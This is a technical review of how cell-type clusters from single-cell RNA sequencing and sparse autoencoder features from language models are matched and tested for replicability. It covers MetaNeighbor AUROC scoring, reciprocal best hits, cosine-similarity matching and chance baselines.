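# Replicability of cell taxonomies and feature dictionaries across datasets and random seeds

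## Cell clusters, learned features and what it means to find them again

Replicability is the degree to which a second attempt at an inventory finds the same units as the first. It is now a concern in two fields that otherwise share little. Neuroscientists sort brain cells into thousands of groups according to which genes the cells use, and hope that these groups correspond to real kinds of cell. Researchers who study artificial neural networks train small auxiliary networks, called sparse autoencoders (SAEs), to break a larger network's internal activity into thousands of components, which they hope correspond to concepts the larger network uses. In both cases an algorithm produces the list, and there is no known correct list to check it against. Another run, dataset or laboratory may produce a different list.

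### From brain tissue to a tree of clusters

Almost every cell of an animal carries the same genes, but at any moment a cell copies only some of them into messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule from which it builds proteins. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts those copies in each cell. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* (Luecken and Theis, 2019) summarises the laboratory work. Researchers first digest the tissue to separate its cells. Each cell then goes into its own well or droplet, where chemicals break it open and label its genetic material with a barcode, a short sequence specific to that well or droplet. The barcodes let researchers pool and sequence the material from thousands of cells, then sort the readings by cell. Many protocols also label each molecule, so that duplicates made during amplification are not counted twice. The result is a table of counts with one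 row per barcode and one column per gene, often covering more than 20,000 genes. A barcode does not always correspond to a single cell, because a droplet sometimes traps two cells or none.

Some cells, such as neurons, are hard to extract whole from tissue, so researchers can instead break them open and sequence only the RNA in their nuclei. This discards the mRNA in the rest of the cell and leaves mainly RNA from genes the cell is transcribing at that moment. According to Cole (2025), in *Establishing single cell RNA transcriptomics*, data from whole cells and from nuclei are generally easy to compare, though some cell types appear in different proportions.

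Cole also describes how analysts usually get from the table to clusters. They first drop barcodes with too little information. They then divide each cell's counts by the cell's total and take logarithms, so that a cell does not look unusual just because the machine read it more often. Most genes barely vary between cells, so analysts keep the ones that vary most (2,000 by convention) and compress them into principal components, a smaller set of combined axes capturing most of the variation. Next, they build a graph linking each cell to the cells most similar to it, and use an algorithm to divide the graph into clusters, which are groups of cells with similar gene expression. To get finer clusters, analysts take one cluster, select the genes that vary inside it and repeat the procedure. Cole thinks how far to go depends largely on what the analyst wants to know, so the number of clusters is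 partly a matter of choice.

A taxonomy arranges clusters in nested levels. For the whole mouse brain, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, profiled about 7 million cells, kept about 4 million after quality control and ended with 5,322 clusters. To build the tree, they measured how strongly the expression of transcription factor genes correlated between each pair of clusters. They chose these genes, whose products switch other genes on and off, because they best resolved the broad relationships. An algorithm then grouped the clusters into 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses and 34 classes. The team revised the placement of a small fraction of clusters by hand, so rerunning the software on the same data would not reproduce the published tree exactly.

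A cluster is not yet a cell type, which biologists take to be a real kind of cell. Miller, Gouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Common cell type nomenclature for the mammalian brain*, call clusters "provisional cell types" and define a taxonomy as the output of a specific algorithm on a specific dataset.

### From activations to a dictionary of features

Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons, provided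 that only a few concepts are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions.

It has two halves. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes a list z of n numbers, and the decoder uses z to rebuild x:

z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + b = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

E and D are matrices of learned weights, e and b are learned offsets, and σ is a function that leaves most entries of z at zero. Usually n is much larger than the number of entries in x. A feature is one of the n units. Its activation zᵢ is how strongly it is present in x, and its decoder vector dᵢ, a column of D, is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. The full set of decoder vectors is the dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, represent each feature by its decoder vector, scaled to length one, so comparing two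 features means comparing two directions. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, call the learned unit a latent and keep "feature" for the concept it may represent.

There are several ways to enforce sparsity, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, compare the two most common. In the older design σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

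‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which drives most entries of z to zero during training. The researcher has to tune λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, and the penalty also shrinks the entries that remain nonzero. The TopK design instead keeps the k largest entries of z, sets the others to zero and trains on the reconstruction error alone. Later variants change how the model selects which entries to keep. For example, BatchTopK fixes the number of active units over a batch of activations instead of for each activation, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for every feature.

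The number of features in a dictionary, like the number of clusters, is partly the researcher's choice. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

### One cluster per cell, several features per activation

The units of the two procedures match fairly well. A cell corresponds to an activation vector, a gene to a neuron, and a cluster to a feature. But the units combine differently in each procedure.

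A taxonomy assigns each cell to exactly one group at every level, so each cell in the mouse atlas belongs to one cluster, one supertype, one subclass and one class. Yao and colleagues also defined seven broader "neighbourhoods" of related classes but left them out of the hierarchy, partly because they overlap. An activation, by contrast, is a sum of several features. In the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, the SAE rebuilds each activation from at most 64 of the dictionary's 16,384 features.

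*Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) expresses clustering as x ≈ Da, where the columns of D are the cluster centres and the list a contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. An SAE's decoder has the same form apart from the offset b, but several entries of a may be non-zero, and each may take any positive value. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE generalises k-means, a standard clustering method that replaces every data point with the nearest cluster centre. With n centres, k-means divides the input space into n regions. A TopK SAE with n features can in principle have a separate region for every choice of k features, which comes to more than 10¹⁸⁰ regions when k is 64 and n is 16,384. The pipelines for brain cells cluster a graph instead of running k-means, but they also assign one label to each cell.

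Finding a cluster again means something different from finding a feature again. A cluster has a list of members, so if a second clustering of the same cells draws a boundary elsewhere, the cells that leave one cluster must enter another, and one can count how many stayed. A feature has no exclusive members, and a second SAE may reconstruct the same activation from different features. For example, a dictionary that contains d₁ and d₂ needs two features to reconstruct the activation 3d₁ + 3d₂, but a dictionary that contains the direction halfway between them can reconstruct it equally well with one. So "40% of clusters recur" and "40% of features recur" would describe different things, however the figures were calculated.

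### Four kinds of repetition

Both percentages also depend on what changed between the two attempts. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproducibility (the same data and code give the same result), replicability (a study with new data gives a consistent result) and generalizability (the result extends to other contexts or populations). These categories are a little too coarse for clusters and features. A rerun with a new random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, uses the same data and code but can give a different answer. "New data" might mean one more mouse in the same laboratory, or a different laboratory with a different technique. This section therefore distinguishes four cases.

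| What is new | Cells: fixed | Cells: changed | SAEs: fixed | SAEs: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Count table, software, settings | Random choices in the neighbour search and the graph clustering | Network, layer, training data, settings | Starting weights |
| Sample | Species, brain region, laboratory, protocol | Animals and cells | Network, layer, source of text, SAE design | Activations used for training |
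| Laboratory or technique | Species, brain region | Protocol, sequencing method or clustering method, usually with new animals | Network, layer | SAE design, training recipe or source of text |
| System | Usually the brain region | Species | Usually the SAE design | Network |

Changing the seed tests only the procedure. Paulo and Belrose, for example, trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order and varied only the starting weights. *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis* lists the random steps in single-cell analysis, which include the approximate search for each cell's nearest neighbours, the graph clustering and the two-dimensional plots that usually accompany the clusters. Cole points out that the standard tools fix the seed for those plots, so a newcomer gets the same picture every time and may never learn that it depends partly on chance.

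To get a new sample from the same source, a neuroscientist sequences more animals with the same protocol. For SAEs, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, held the network, the layer and the SAE's settings constant and trained on 1%, 5%, 10% or all of the activations from a stream of text. The smaller runs differ from the full one in both the amount of data and which data they use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resampling. That would require two separate samples of equal size.

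Comparisons between laboratories usually change many things at once. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* (French, Suresh and Gillis, 2025) compares the atlas of Yao and colleagues with another whole-brain atlas, which was made from nuclei and has 5,030 clusters. The two atlas teams sampled brain regions in different proportions and clustered their data independently. The nearest equivalent for SAEs is to train a different design, such as ReLU instead of TopK, on the same layer of the same network.

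Replication is hardest when the system itself changes, because the measurements no longer line up automatically. *A spatially-resolved transcriptional atlas of the murine dorsal pons at single-cell resolution* compares neuron clusters from mouse and human brainstem after translating gene names with a table of corresponding genes. No such table exists for two separately trained networks. The seventeenth neuron of one has no particular relation to the seventeenth neuron of the other, and the networks' activation vectors may differ in length.

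A change lower in the table usually includes some of the changes above it. A cluster that fails to reappear in another laboratory might also have failed to reappear under a new seed in the first one, so the cross-laboratory comparison alone cannot show whether the laboratory or the seed is responsible. A successful match can also be misread if it depends on something the two attempts shared. Paulo and Belrose mention a concurrent study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They later learned from the team that trained the SAEs that all of those SAEs had started from the same random seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on it. Replication reports therefore need to state carefully what stayed the same between attempts as well as what changed.

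### Why units need matching before anyone can compare them

Neither inventory has a natural order. For SAEs this follows from the formula. Let P be a matrix that shuffles the n units. Shuffle the encoder's rows to get PE and Pe, and shuffle the decoder's columns in the same way to get DPᵀ. Since σ treats all positions alike, the new SAE's output is

DPᵀσ(PEx + Pe) + b = DPᵀPσ(Ex + e) + b = Dσ(Ex + e) + b,

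which is the output of the old one. Paulo and Belrose use this argument to explain why nobody can compare two SAEs entry by entry: their weights might look entirely different although they contain the same features. Ghosh and colleagues build the point into their definition of distance. For two dictionaries D and D′ they take the smallest value of ‖D − D′P‖ over all possible shuffles P, and this is zero exactly when both contain the same directions.

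Cluster numbers and names are no better a guide. French and colleagues paired cluster 5201 of the single-cell atlas with a cluster called Ex_Gabra6_Gabrd in the single-nucleus atlas. A reader could hardly guess from these labels that both clusters consist of granule cells, small neurons of the cerebellum. Other studies use names like "interneuron 1", which Miller and colleagues say make direct comparison daunting. The problem arises even within one institution. *Annotation Comparison Explorer (ACE)* offers tables for translating between the successive taxonomies of the Allen Institute, the Seattle organisation behind the atlas of Yao and colleagues.

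Standard names for cell types are spreading. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* describes reference taxonomies that supply these names and software that transfers them to new datasets. Shared names help researchers communicate, but transferring them is a weaker test of replicability than it may seem, because the software starts from the existing clusters. Testing replicability requires clustering the new cells independently and then checking whether the resulting clusters match the existing ones.

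Looking for counterparts requires a rule for what counts as a match. For cell clusters, French and colleagues use MetaNeighbor, a program that scores how well similarity in gene expression identifies the cells of a given cluster across datasets. For features, the usual measure is the cosine similarity between two decoder vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

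## How cell clusters are matched across datasets

Researchers can compare clusters using a few marker genes, which are genes whose expression is typical of one cell type, but the matches are often not one-to-one. Two early studies divided the inhibitory neurons of the mouse cortex, called interneurons, into 16 and 23 subtypes. When the later team compared the two lists by marker genes, a few subtypes matched one-to-one, some matched several others and some matched none. *Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data* (Crow, Paul and colleagues, 2018) introduced MetaNeighbor, a method for quantifying such comparisons.

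If a cluster reflects a real kind of cell, its expression pattern in one dataset should help identify the same kind of cell in another. MetaNeighbor tests this by hiding the cluster labels of one dataset, ranking that dataset's cells by their similarity to a cluster from another dataset, and then checking the labels of the top-ranked cells.

### From expression to a ranked list of cells

The program starts by choosing genes. In each dataset, it sorts the genes into ten bins by average expression, drops the bin with the highest expression and takes the most variable quarter of each remaining bin. It then keeps only the genes selected in every dataset. According to Bioconductor's *MetaNeighbor*, a guide from the repository that distributes the program, the usual cut-offs for a good score may not apply when fewer than 200 genes are left. If two or three datasets share very few variable genes,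 they may contain different cell types altogether, and the guide advises against using MetaNeighbor on them.

The program then computes the Spearman correlation between every pair of cells. It ranks the chosen genes within each cell from lowest to highest expression and correlates the ranks of the two cells. Taking logarithms, or dividing by a cell's total count, does not change the order of its genes, so two laboratories that differ only in these steps get the same correlations.

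The result is a network that links every cell to every other cell, with the correlation as the strength of the link. The program replaces these strengths with their ranks and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. Ranking limits the influence of extreme correlations and gives the link strengths the same distribution whichever genes were used.

Then the program hides the labels of one dataset and scores each of its cells by neighbour voting. For a hidden cell i and a target cluster from a visible dataset, the score is

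s(i) = (wᵢ₁y₁ + wᵢ₂y₂ + …) / (wᵢ₁ + wᵢ₂ + …).

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between cells i and j, and yⱼ is 1 if cell j has the target label and 0 otherwise. The numerator is the total strength of cell i's links to the target cluster. The denominator, called the node degree, is the total strength of its links to all cells.

Dividing by a cell's total links lowers the score of a cell that resembles all the others equally. Suppose there are four labelled cells, two of them in the target cluster. Hidden cell A has links of 0.9 and 0.8 to those two and links of 0.3 and 0.2 to the others. Hidden cell B has a link of 0.9 to all four. Before the division, B has the stronger total link to the target cluster (1.8 against 1.7). After it, A scores 1.7/2.2, or about 0.77, and B scores 1.8/3.6, or 0.5.

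Finally, the program ranks the hidden cells by their scores, comparing each cell only with others from the same dataset. This helps when the two datasets come from different techniques. Whole cells and nuclei, for example, give systematically different counts, so every nucleus might correlate weakly with every whole cell. If that lowers all the hidden cells' scores equally, their order stays the same. Analysts therefore don't have to merge the datasets or correct one to resemble the other, as several other methods require. In the original form of the test, the program repeats the procedure with each dataset hidden in turn and averages the results.

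### Turning the ranking into an AUROC

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen cell of the target cluster ranks above a randomly chosen other cell. Suppose the hidden dataset contains N cells of the target cluster and M other cells. Give the least similar cell rank 1 and the most similar cell rank N + M, and let R be the sum of the ranks of the target cells. Then

AUROC = R/(N × M) − (N + 1)/(2M).

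The formula is a quick way to count the pairs in which a target cell outranks a non-target cell. If the target cells took the N lowest places, their ranks would add up to N(N + 1)/2. Each place they gain above that adds one such pair, so there are R − N(N + 1)/2 of them. Dividing by N × M, the total number of pairs, gives the formula.

If two of five cells belong to the target cluster and have ranks 5 and 3, then N = 2, M = 3 and R = 8, so the AUROC is 8/6 − 3/6 = 5/6. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because the cell with rank 5 is above all three cells outside the cluster and the cell with rank 3 is above two of them, which makes five pairs out of six.

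Random ranking would give an average score of 0.5. A score near 0 is as informative as a score near 1, because it means the target cells are consistently the least similar.

### Neurons are easy to tell from other cells

Crow and colleagues first tested MetaNeighbor on an undisputed distinction, that between neurons and non-neuronal cells, using eight datasets with 13,928 cells in total. They used 106 sets of genes grouped by biological function, then random sets of the same sizes. The average AUROC was about 0.80, and every random set did better than chance. A second test, separating 2,809 excitatory neurons from 1,162 inhibitory neurons across four datasets, was harder, with an average AUROC of 0.69. Random gene sets again did nearly as well as functional ones.

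Larger random sets of genes scored higher. The mean score rose from 0.75 for 100 genes to 0.87 for 800 according to the paper's text, but from 0.80 to 0.90 according to a figure caption. Genes that were more variable also tended to give higher scores, although the most variable 1% were useless, with a score of 0.47.

Random genes work because neurons differ from other cells in the expression of a great many genes. Laboratories can therefore be compared even if they don't both measure a particular marker well. But if almost any few hundred genes can identify neurons in another laboratory's data, a high score for neurons is only weak evidence that the same laboratories would agree on one of 5,000 fine clusters.

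The team therefore made the task artificially harder, using three datasets that each had more than 100 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons. To simulate a rare cell type, they removed excitatory neurons until these made up between 20% and 1% of the cells, sometimes leaving only one in the hidden dataset. To simulate a subtle difference, they replaced part of each excitatory neuron's expression profile with values from a real inhibitory neuron they had set aside. They repeated each combination 100 times.

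The scores hardly changed when a cell type was rare, and they fell slowly as its profile became more similar to another type's. With the functional gene set that had performed best, the average AUROC was still 0.71 when almost 90% of the profile came from an inhibitory neuron, and it fell to chance only when that share exceeded 99%. Highly variable genes, the standard choice, did as well or better, and selecting them doesn't require knowing in advance which cells correspond.

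The rarity result carries over to real data fairly directly, but the subtlety result is harder to apply. Excitatory and inhibitory neurons differ in so many genes that even a tenth of the profile includes many that distinguish them. Two neighbouring clusters in a fine taxonomy may differ in only a few genes, and Crow and colleagues expected such cases to be difficult for any method.

### Why almost every cluster can score above 0.99

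A one-vs-all score compares the target cluster with all other cells in the dataset, so it depends heavily on what those other cells are. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 cells contains a target cluster of 10 cells, a sibling cluster of 10 cells that is indistinguishable from it, and 980 cells of quite different kinds. All 20 cells of the two clusters rank above the 980, but their order among themselves is random. On average, each target cell outranks the 980 unrelated cells and half of the 10 siblings, so

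one-vs-all AUROC = (980 + 5)/990 ≈ 0.995.

Comparing the target only with its sibling leaves out the 980 unrelated cells. Each target cell then outranks half of the sibling cells on average, so the score is 5/10 = 0.5.

So the same cluster looks almost perfectly replicable on one score and not at all on the other. The 0.995 is correct, but it mostly reflects how many unrelated cells the dataset contains. With 80 unrelated cells instead of 980, the score would be 85/90, or about 0.94. In an atlas of millions of cells, a cluster could be indistinguishable from a tenth of the atlas and still score about 0.95 if it ranked above the other nine tenths.

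Real datasets show the same effect. *Protocol 1*, a worked example from the Gillis lab, which maintains MetaNeighbor, compares four human pancreas datasets. About 65% of the cells are endocrine (hormone-producing). Any non-endocrine cluster from one dataset tends to rank all the non-endocrine cells of another dataset above the endocrine ones, so two unrelated non-endocrine clusters will score above 0.65. If the ranking among the non-endocrine cells were random, they would score about 0.65 + 0.35/2, or 0.83.

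Analysts can distinguish similar cell types more clearly by restricting the comparison to related cells. When the Gillis lab kept only the endocrine cells, chose new variable genes and ran the program again, the five main hormone-producing types still matched their counterparts with scores close to 1, but the scores between different types dropped sharply. Alpha and beta cells, for example, looked rather similar in the full dataset but very different in the restricted one.

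To compute a best-vs-next score for each reference cluster, the program automatically finds the two most similar clusters in the hidden dataset and calculates the AUROC for the cells of the closest against the cells of the second closest. The Gillis lab calls this "one-vs-best". This score can be much lower than the one-vs-all score. In the whole-brain comparison by French and colleagues, almost every cluster had a one-vs-all score above 0.95, but the best-vs-next scores averaged only about 0.6.

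Even 0.5 is slightly too low a baseline for a best-vs-next score. The program treats whichever cluster scores higher as the best match, so chance differences between equally good matches can only raise the score. For two interchangeable clusters of k cells each, the standard deviation of the AUROC is √((2k + 1)/(12k²)) if the cells' scores are independent, and the average distance from 0.5 is about 0.8 times that. The expected score is therefore about 0.61 for clusters of 10 cells and 0.53 for clusters of 100. Cells from the same animal are not fully independent, so the real bias may be larger.

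### Reciprocal best hits, and how many to expect by chance

An AUROC measures how well two clusters match, but every cluster has a highest-scoring match in the other dataset, even if its true counterpart is missing. Analysts therefore usually look for reciprocal best hits, pairs of clusters from different datasets that are each other's highest-scoring match.

In the pancreas data, this rule exposed false matches for mast cells, a type of immune cell. Two of the four datasets have no mast cell cluster. When the Gillis lab used mast cells from another dataset as the reference, the best matches in these two were connective-tissue clusters, labelled "stellate" in one and "mesenchymal" in the other. When those clusters were the reference, they had better matches than mast cells. This lack of reciprocity suggested that mast cells had no real counterpart in the two datasets.

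Scores usually differ between the two directions, because each ranks the cells of a different dataset. *The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass* (Werner, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) explains how to combine the two scores with a threshold. If cluster A scores 0.95 for cluster B and B scores 0.93 for A, and neither has a better match, they count as a reciprocal pair at any threshold up to 0.93.

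An idealised calculation gives two very different estimates of how many reciprocal best hits would appear if the scores were meaningless, depending on how the two directions are related.

Suppose one dataset has n clusters and the other has m, and fill an n by m table with random scores, one for each pair. The scores are symmetric, meaning that A's score for B is the same as B's score for A. A pair is a reciprocal best hit if its score is the highest in both its row and its column. The row and the column together contain n + m − 1 scores, and each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 1/(n + m − 1). There are nm pairs, and the expected number of reciprocal best hits is

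nm/(n + m − 1).

When n and m are equal and large, this is about n/2, so about half of all clusters would have a reciprocal partner by chance.

Suppose the scores in the two directions are random and independent. The probability that B is A's best match is then 1/m, and the probability that A is B's best match is 1/n, so the two are reciprocal best matches with probability 1/(nm). Since there are nm pairs, the expected number of reciprocal best matches is one, however many clusters the datasets have.

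MetaNeighbor fits neither case exactly. Its two directions rely on the same correlations between cells, so they are far from independent, and by default the program averages them, which makes the table symmetric. But the scores in the table are also related, because similar clusters have similar scores. One cluster may be the best match for many others, which reduces the number of reciprocal pairs. Shuffling the cluster labels among closely related cells and rerunning the whole analysis would give a more realistic baseline.

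Still, the symmetric formula shows why the number of pairs is weak evidence by itself. For the two interneuron studies, with 16 and 23 subtypes, it gives 368/38, or about 9.7 pairs. In Bioconductor's example, which uses interneurons from these studies, the program finds nine. For the 5,322 and 5,030 clusters of the two whole-brain atlases, the formula gives about 2,586 pairs, more than the 2,009 that French and colleagues found. Neither result means that the matches are random. Eight of the nine interneuron pairs have an AUROC of at least 0.91, whereas random groups of interneurons would score close to 0.5. But evidence for the matches has to come from the scores, or from something the matching didn't use, such as where in the brain the cells lie.

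### Eleven interneuron subtypes

The main result of Crow and colleagues concerns the interneurons, where nobody knew the right answer in advance. They added a third dataset of their own to the two published ones, for a total of 1,583 cells and 45 subtype labels, with 23 and 16 labels from the published datasets and 6 from their own. They defined their six groups by genetic labelling rather than by clustering, picking out cells using features such as marker genes, developmental origin and position in the cortex. Researchers had already studied the shape and electrical behaviour of these populations.

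The team used each subtype in turn as the reference and scored every subtype in the other datasets against all interneurons. They accepted pairs that were reciprocal best hits or had an AUROC of at least 0.95. This gave 11 replicated subtypes, which covered 24 of the 45 labels (53%). Two of the 11 appeared in all three datasets, and the other nine appeared in two. Their scores on the highly variable genes ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. The best match was a rare interneuron with long-range connections, which each dataset's team had isolated under a different name: "Int1", "Sst Chodl" and "Som-Nos1".

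The 53% understates the agreement in one respect. Under a reciprocal rule, each cluster can have at most one partner in another dataset, so when one team reports 16 subtypes and another reports 23, at least seven of the 23 can't have a reciprocal partner. Some of the unmatched labels are probably parts of a larger group that both teams saw. For example, nearly all the subtypes in the 23-subtype study that express the gene *Pvalb* scored above 0.9 against a single broad group in the third dataset, but the table lists only one of them as its match. Crow and colleagues suggest that these subtypes may together form one more general type.

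In another respect the figures are too high, as the team warned. The original researchers had grouped most of the cells by gene expression, and MetaNeighbor then used gene expression to test the groups. Suppose interneurons varied continuously, with no natural boundaries, and two laboratories each divided the continuum into pieces. The cells in one piece would still resemble those in the corresponding piece from the other laboratory, so the score could be high even though neither boundary was real. Crow and colleagues concluded that firmer evidence would have to come from other kinds of data.

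This criticism applies less to six of the 11 subtypes. Each of the six includes one of the genetically labelled groups, so at least one side of the match has a basis other than clustering. All six groups had a reciprocal best hit in the older data, which is probably the strongest evidence in the study. The other five subtypes are supported only by agreement between two clusterings.

Some matches also depend on the details of the analysis. In the 2018 results, the subtype "Sncg" matches "Int6" from the other study. Bioconductor's example leaves out the third dataset and uses a subset of about 3,000 genes. There, the reciprocal partner of "Sncg" is "Int5", with a score of 0.96. "Int6" scores 0.92, so a small difference between two high scores determines the match.

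### What the 2021 protocol changed

MetaNeighbor was slow at first, because the number of links in the network grows with the square of the number of cells. Fischer, Crow and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up reproducible research for single-cell transcriptomics using MetaNeighbor*, describe a protocol that typically takes less than five minutes for millions of cells. It relies on an approximation that never builds the network. Rank the genes within each cell, subtract the mean rank and scale the resulting list of numbers to length one. Call this list rᵢ for cell i. The Spearman correlation of two cells is then the dot product rᵢ · rⱼ, and a cell's total correlation with a cluster is

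rᵢ · r₁ + rᵢ · r₂ + … = rᵢ · (r₁ + r₂ + …).

The sum in brackets is the same for every hidden cell, so the program computes it once per cluster. To do this, it has to skip the step that ranks the links. Bioconductor reports that the scores change slightly but the overall pattern stays the same. With 10,000 cells and ten gene sets, the exact version took about an hour on a laptop, and the approximation took ten seconds on a faster desktop.

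The same shortcut lets researchers save a large reference taxonomy as a small file and compare new data with it. The Gillis lab's *Protocol 2* does this with seven datasets and 482,712 cells from *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex*. But the comparison runs only from the reference to the new data, so it can't find reciprocal best hits.

A high score alone can suggest a match between two very different cell types when one of them has no counterpart in the new data. In the example, the new data were the interneurons from the 23-subtype study. "Sst Chodl", the rare long-range subtype, scored above 0.9999 with the reference cluster of the same name in all seven datasets. It also scored above 0.98 with "L6b Ror1", a cluster of excitatory neurons that is only distantly related to it. The new data contained no excitatory neurons, so the long-range interneurons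 were the closest available match for "L6b Ror1".

The Gillis lab dealt with this by restricting the reference to inhibitory clusters and then using best-vs-next scores. "Sst Chodl" still scored about 1 with the cluster of the same name in every reference dataset, and the next-best match scored 0.43. The subtype "Sst Tacstd2" scored above 0.95 with two different reference clusters, which suggests that the reference divides that population more finely.

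The protocol combines best-vs-next scoring, the most important addition for judging fine clusters, with a new way of grouping matches across several datasets. Clusters linked by reciprocal best hits form a meta-cluster. According to the Bioconductor manual, the score must exceed the threshold in both directions, but a meta-cluster needs only a chain of links. If cluster 1 matches clusters 2 and 3, all three belong together even if 2 and 3 don't match each other. A large meta-cluster is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if every pair in it matched.

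In the pancreas data, the Gillis lab found 12 meta-clusters, seven of which included clusters from all four datasets. Eight clusters had no strong match, and the lab notes that unmatched clusters usually contain damaged cells, mixtures or droplets with two cells. The earlier one-vs-all analysis of the same data was more permissive. Its reciprocal best hits included a pair (AUROC 0.91) in which both clusters were labelled "nan", the software's placeholder for a missing value. That pair does not form a meta-cluster under the stricter rule.

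The thresholds are rules of thumb. Based on experience, the Gillis lab recommends 0.9 for one-vs-all scores and 0.7 for best-vs-next scores. Werner and colleagues, who include the head of that lab, accepted reciprocal scores of 0.60 when they looked for interneuron clusters that recur across eight mouse datasets. By the calculation above, two interchangeable clusters of only 10 cells would reach 0.60 on a best-vs-next score about half the time.

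## How features are matched across dictionaries

MetaNeighbor scores a match between clusters by ranking cells. The usual score for features, the cosine similarity of two decoder vectors d and d′, is a single formula:

cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖),

which is simply the dot product when both have length one. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that this calculation needs only the SAEs' weights, so nobody has to run the network or collect activations.

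The usual threshold for a match is a cosine of 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. At that threshold, the best approximation of d by a scaled copy of d′ captures only 0.7², or 49%, of d's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold and found that a stricter one lowers the share of recurring features for every SAE design they tested but doesn't change how the designs rank.

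### Three rules for choosing a partner

The simplest rule is nearest-neighbour matching, which pairs each feature in dictionary A with the feature in dictionary B that has the highest cosine similarity to it. The average of these similarities is called the mean maximum cosine similarity. Several features in A may have the same neighbour in B.

In one-to-one matching, each feature can appear in only one pair. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one matching with the largest total cosine similarity.

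Suppose that A has two features, a₁ and a₂, pointing at 0° and 45° in a plane, and B has two features, b₁ and b₂, pointing at 25° and 105°. Their cosines are:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.91 | −0.26 |
| a₂ | 0.94 | 0.50 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁. The mean maximum cosine is 0.92, and both features of A count as matched. One-to-one matching maximises the total cosine, so it pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, which gives 1.41, rather than a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, which gives 0.68. The cosine between a₂ and b₂ is below the threshold, so only half of A's features count as matched.

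The mean maximum cosine also depends on which dictionary comes first. Starting from B, it is only (0.94 + 0.50)/2, or 0.72. Because the Hungarian algorithm maximises the total cosine, it does not match a₂ with b₁, even though they are the closest pair in the table and would be reciprocal best hits by the rule for clusters.

The two rules rarely give different matches when only the seed differs. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matched features hardly changed when they switched rules. Gerasimov and colleagues divided the number of features that both rules matched by the number that at least one rule matched, and got 0.978. The choice matters more for dictionaries of different sizes, because a one-to-one rule leaves the larger dictionary's extra features unmatched.

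Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule that also considers a feature's row in the encoder matrix, which determines the inputs that activate it. In their SAEs, this row and the decoder vector start identical but can diverge during training. Paulo and Belrose therefore run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder vectors, and count a feature as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. The average cosine was 0.72 for features with the same partner in both runs and 0.33 for features with different partners.

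*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the mean maximum cosine, the share of features whose nearest neighbour has a cosine above 0.7, and the share that pass the strict rule. Two details of its method could affect such figures in any study. It ignores the sign of the cosine, so two features that point in opposite directions can match even though they push the reconstruction opposite ways. It also counts a feature as alive only if the cosine between its encoder row and decoder vector is above 0.1, and a percentage can change considerably depending on whether dead features stay in the denominator.

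### What two random dictionaries would score

Even unrelated dictionaries have a mean maximum cosine above zero, because each feature gets to choose the best of thousands of candidates. The cosine between a fixed vector and a random one in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For large d its distribution is close to normal. The largest of m independent draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, so the chance level is about

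√(2 ln m / d).

For 32,768 features in 768 dimensions, the formula gives √(20.8/768), or about 0.16. This is a slight overestimate at this size, and the expected value is closer to 0.15. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the limiting distributions of the smallest and largest angles among random vectors.

The chance level depends much more on the dimension than on dictionary size. Doubling the number of features raises it only from 0.164 to 0.170, but with 128 dimensions instead of 768 it would be about 0.40. In 768 dimensions, the usual threshold of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations from a cosine of zero, so random directions would practically never pass it. An average cosine is easier to misread, because 0.4 would be far above chance with 768 dimensions but no better than chance with 128.

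Without a similarity threshold, the number of matched pairs would not show whether features replicate, because random dictionaries also produce many matches. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the earlier formula for reciprocal best hits applies, and two random dictionaries of 32,768 features each would have about 16,000 reciprocal best hits. The Hungarian algorithm would match every feature.

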